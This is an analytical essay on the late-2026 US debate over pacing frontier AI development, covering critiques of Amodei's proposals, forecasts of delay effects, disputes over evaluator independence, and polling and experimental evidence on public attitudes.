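There is no sign that fewer people hold intermediate views. The CBS poll found that most Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, and many experts put the risk between the two camps' estimates. Support for pacing has grown inside the industry. Johnston notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk have joined Amodei in endorsing the need for ways to pace AI. Rao (2026) sums up an accelerationist argument for pacing as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

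Some of this agreement may be in wording only. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed the July letter and commented that the world must "coordinate to slow down the race", but the letter does not demand a slowdown. News reports such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) attributed this stronger demand to everyone who signed. The signatories also chose to sign and are a small fraction of their companies' employees, so the letter is good evidence that support exists among senior staff, but not of how common it is.

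### Does pacing favour the leading companies?

Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead of its rivals when Amodei suggested slowing down, and it already did much of the testing he wanted governments to require of everyone. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

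Slowing down does benefit whoever is in front. If a company is three months ahead of a rival and both halve their speed, the rival needs six months to get to where the leader is now, so the leader could sell the better model for twice as long. Amodei concedes part of the objection, writing that his strategy of setting an example works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

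But some facts do not fit the theory that pacing is a plan to protect the leading companies. John Schulman, who signed the letter, works for a much younger company. Anthropic also delayed its own training without any promise from its rivals, which gave them at least six weeks to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they obey the new rules, and states to remain free to pass stricter ones, which is the opposite of what a company would ask for if it wanted the law to shield it.

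Karpf's stronger complaint is about enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs them with the threat of large fines. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. His November outline goes further and would make both testing and access legal duties, which largely answers the complaint. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, and the outline's broad principles leave that open.

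### Would pacing do enough?

Stricter safety advocates think Amodei asks for too little. The AI Futures Project has modelled his measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that a six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small partly because research continues during the delay.

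Waiting periods would have a larger effect. If every improved AI model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping with AI research, the forecasting model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two months later. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. These figures are medians of wide ranges and depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

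Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of how much time the delay gives everyone, because Amodei is describing how much it sets Anthropic back in the race.

Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both estimates are right, the United States could get much of the time it needs by using up its lead. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, which would probably require an agreement with China. The project would therefore pause AI research as soon as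 possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if negotiations failed.

Lifland would resume AI development if talks failed, which partly addresses Amodei's worry that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But a country that paused could not be sure of regaining its lead. It would also have to judge when talks had failed, while its rival would have a strong incentive to prolong them.

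Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects to the whole strategy of leading by example, because Anthropic has to race in order to lead and its racing encourages others to race too. He also considers Anthropic's safety standards "still woefully inadequate". Yet both critics support much of what Amodei wants Congress to do, so criticism like this does little to make an intermediate position harder to hold. Lifland backs Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei about liability and the powers of the states.

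### What a moderate view costs

Officials in the Trump administration have been much more hostile. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth had accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that another senior Pentagon official had called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini also described a fear that such attacks would break up the agreement forming on AI rules. There was little sign that the attacks had reassured the public, since a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

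Critics on both sides have targeted METR. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens safety evaluators to a "censorship industry" of supposedly neutral experts. It also criticises METR's chief executive for having advocated open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR described the agents' messages accurately.

A conflict of interest would be more relevant. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and says it takes no funding from frontier companies. People in the field told Curi that it has always been small and close-knit, which explains the connection but doesn't make the investigators more independent.

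Karpf also doubts METR's independence, but for a different reason. If embedded evaluators have the same skills as Anthropic's staff but a fifth of the pay, he expects them to end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company.

Both attacks accuse METR of being too close to Anthropic. But the Foundation for Freedom Online fears that evaluators will have too much power over AI, while Karpf fears they will have too little. Giving evaluators legal authority and public money would answer Karpf but strengthen the foundation's objection. This is a more serious problem for the middle than insults are, because mandatory testing cannot work unless both camps accept a tester. Suggestions so far include the defence contractor Booz Allen and, from Musk, a system in which American and Chinese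 companies review one another's models.

People may also keep moderate views to themselves. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, told the podcast host Qureshi in June that "doomer" had become an extremely effective insult in Washington. Sun thinks the label also steers impressionable young people away from careers in safety by making caution seem opposed to building things. The technical side of the field seemed to her better protected, partly because Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers had spoken out. The spiral of silence theory predicts this reticence, but these are one reporter's impressions, and measuring it would take an anonymous survey of congressional aides and AI company staff.

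There are few documented cases of anyone losing money or a job for holding a moderate view. Anthropic lost its federal business, but that was over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Instructions to government scientists dropped the words "AI safety", but that does not show that any of the scientists lost their jobs. The best example may be Bores, who became the first public target of the industry's largest political fund after he sponsored a bill whose final version mostly requires disclosure.

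People in business seem to risk little by taking an intermediate position. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, and raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors either did not mind his views or did not expect them to affect profits much. Employees who signed the July letter signed it alongside some of their own bosses, so few of them can have been risking their jobs. A Republican official who endorsed METR would be taking a much larger risk.

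### Laws and other decisions

Intermediate positions have done better than either extreme when governments have had to decide. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and no American government has enacted a pause or a ban on superintelligence. But California and New York passed transparency laws, and Governor Hochul signed New York's in the same month that President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state rules.

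This comparison overstates moderates' success, because legislative bargains tend to end in the middle whatever the public mood. Their exact position within that middle is more revealing. Disclosure has become law, but New York's lawmakers had to give up their ban on dangerous releases, and Congress has required neither outside testing nor limits on the speed of AI development.

The White House has accepted outside evaluators, but only as a voluntary measure. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks treated the accord as the end of the matter, while Amodei called it only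 "a start". Both could support it because it mentions possible future laws without proposing any.

The administration argues against compulsion on the grounds that companies can slow down whenever they like. A White House official told Curi that if companies consider the situation so dire, they have every right and ability to "throttle their models". Anthropic's delay shows that one company can do this for six weeks. But the signatories of the July letter were worried about longer delays, which a company could not sustain while its competitors carried on. Their argument would be wrong if companies regularly made long delays alone, but so far none has.

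### Extinction and everyday harms

The fight between the two main camps may also leave less room for people who care most about other harms. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, blames the money flowing to both sides. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, she says policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, at a time when civil rights need more attention.

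Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the related claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In 2025, they reported three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI catastrophe, about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. They then asked participants how much various dangers worried them.

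Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. On average, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Because the groups were large and random, this is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply replace the other in the short term, but it doesn't show what years of such headlines would do.

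It also cannot settle Hickok's complaint, which is about institutions. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else, but institutions have limited money and time. If a foundation has $10 million for work on AI and spends $6 million on extinction, it has $4 million left for everything else, even if its staff care equally about both. A committee with time for ten hearings must divide them in the same way. Warnings about extinction could also attract new donors and additional hearings, in which case nobody else would lose. To find out, researchers would have to track the same foundations' spending and the same committees' schedules over several years.

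### Two ways the acceptable range could change

A moderate who complains that the middle is disappearing could be describing either of two changes. In this example, politicians in both parties can at first safely support any policy from liability to mandatory testing (rungs 2 to 4 on the ladder).

| | 1. No new rules | 2. Liability | 3. Transparency | 4. Mandatory testing | 5. Pacing | 6. Conditional pause | 7. Permanent ban |
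|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | | Both parties | Both parties | Both parties | | | |
| The range moves | | | | Both parties | Both parties | Both parties | |
| The range splits | Party A | Party A | | | Party B | Party B | |

When the range of acceptable views moves up two rungs, it still covers three, so there is as much room for disagreement as before, and supporting mandatory testing is still politically safe. A politician who supports transparency laws may well say that the debate has become extreme, because their unchanged position is now too permissive for both parties.

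When the range of acceptable views splits, transparency and mandatory testing, which both parties used to accept, are no longer safe to support in either. The number of positions that are safe in at least one party still rises from three to four, so that count is a misleading measure of how open the debate is. No position is left for a bill that needs votes from both parties, and a politician in the middle has to join a camp or keep quiet.

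By late 2026, the debate looked more like a shift in which views were acceptable than a split into two camps. In March 2023, people in the White House briefing room laughed at a question about extinction from AI. By the autumn of 2026, a senator was preparing a bill for a pause. Intermediate positions also had support. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had jointly proposed mandatory testing, and majorities of both parties' voters thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, signatories as far apart as Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders had backed a Future of Life Institute declaration that called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

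The range of acceptable views has hardly moved at the end that favours the least regulation. Trump still opposes robust regulation and Sacks still prefers liability, and neither has lost standing in his party for it. The range has therefore widened towards stricter regulation rather than shifted as a whole, so more people now want stricter rules than moderates do, and no fewer want looser ones.

Republicans in the federal government come closest to lacking an intermediate position. They can safely praise an accord under which companies volunteer for outside evaluation, but supporting a law that required the same evaluation would put them in conflict with the White House. Hawley has taken that risk, but he was known as an opponent of large technology companies long before AI became the issue.
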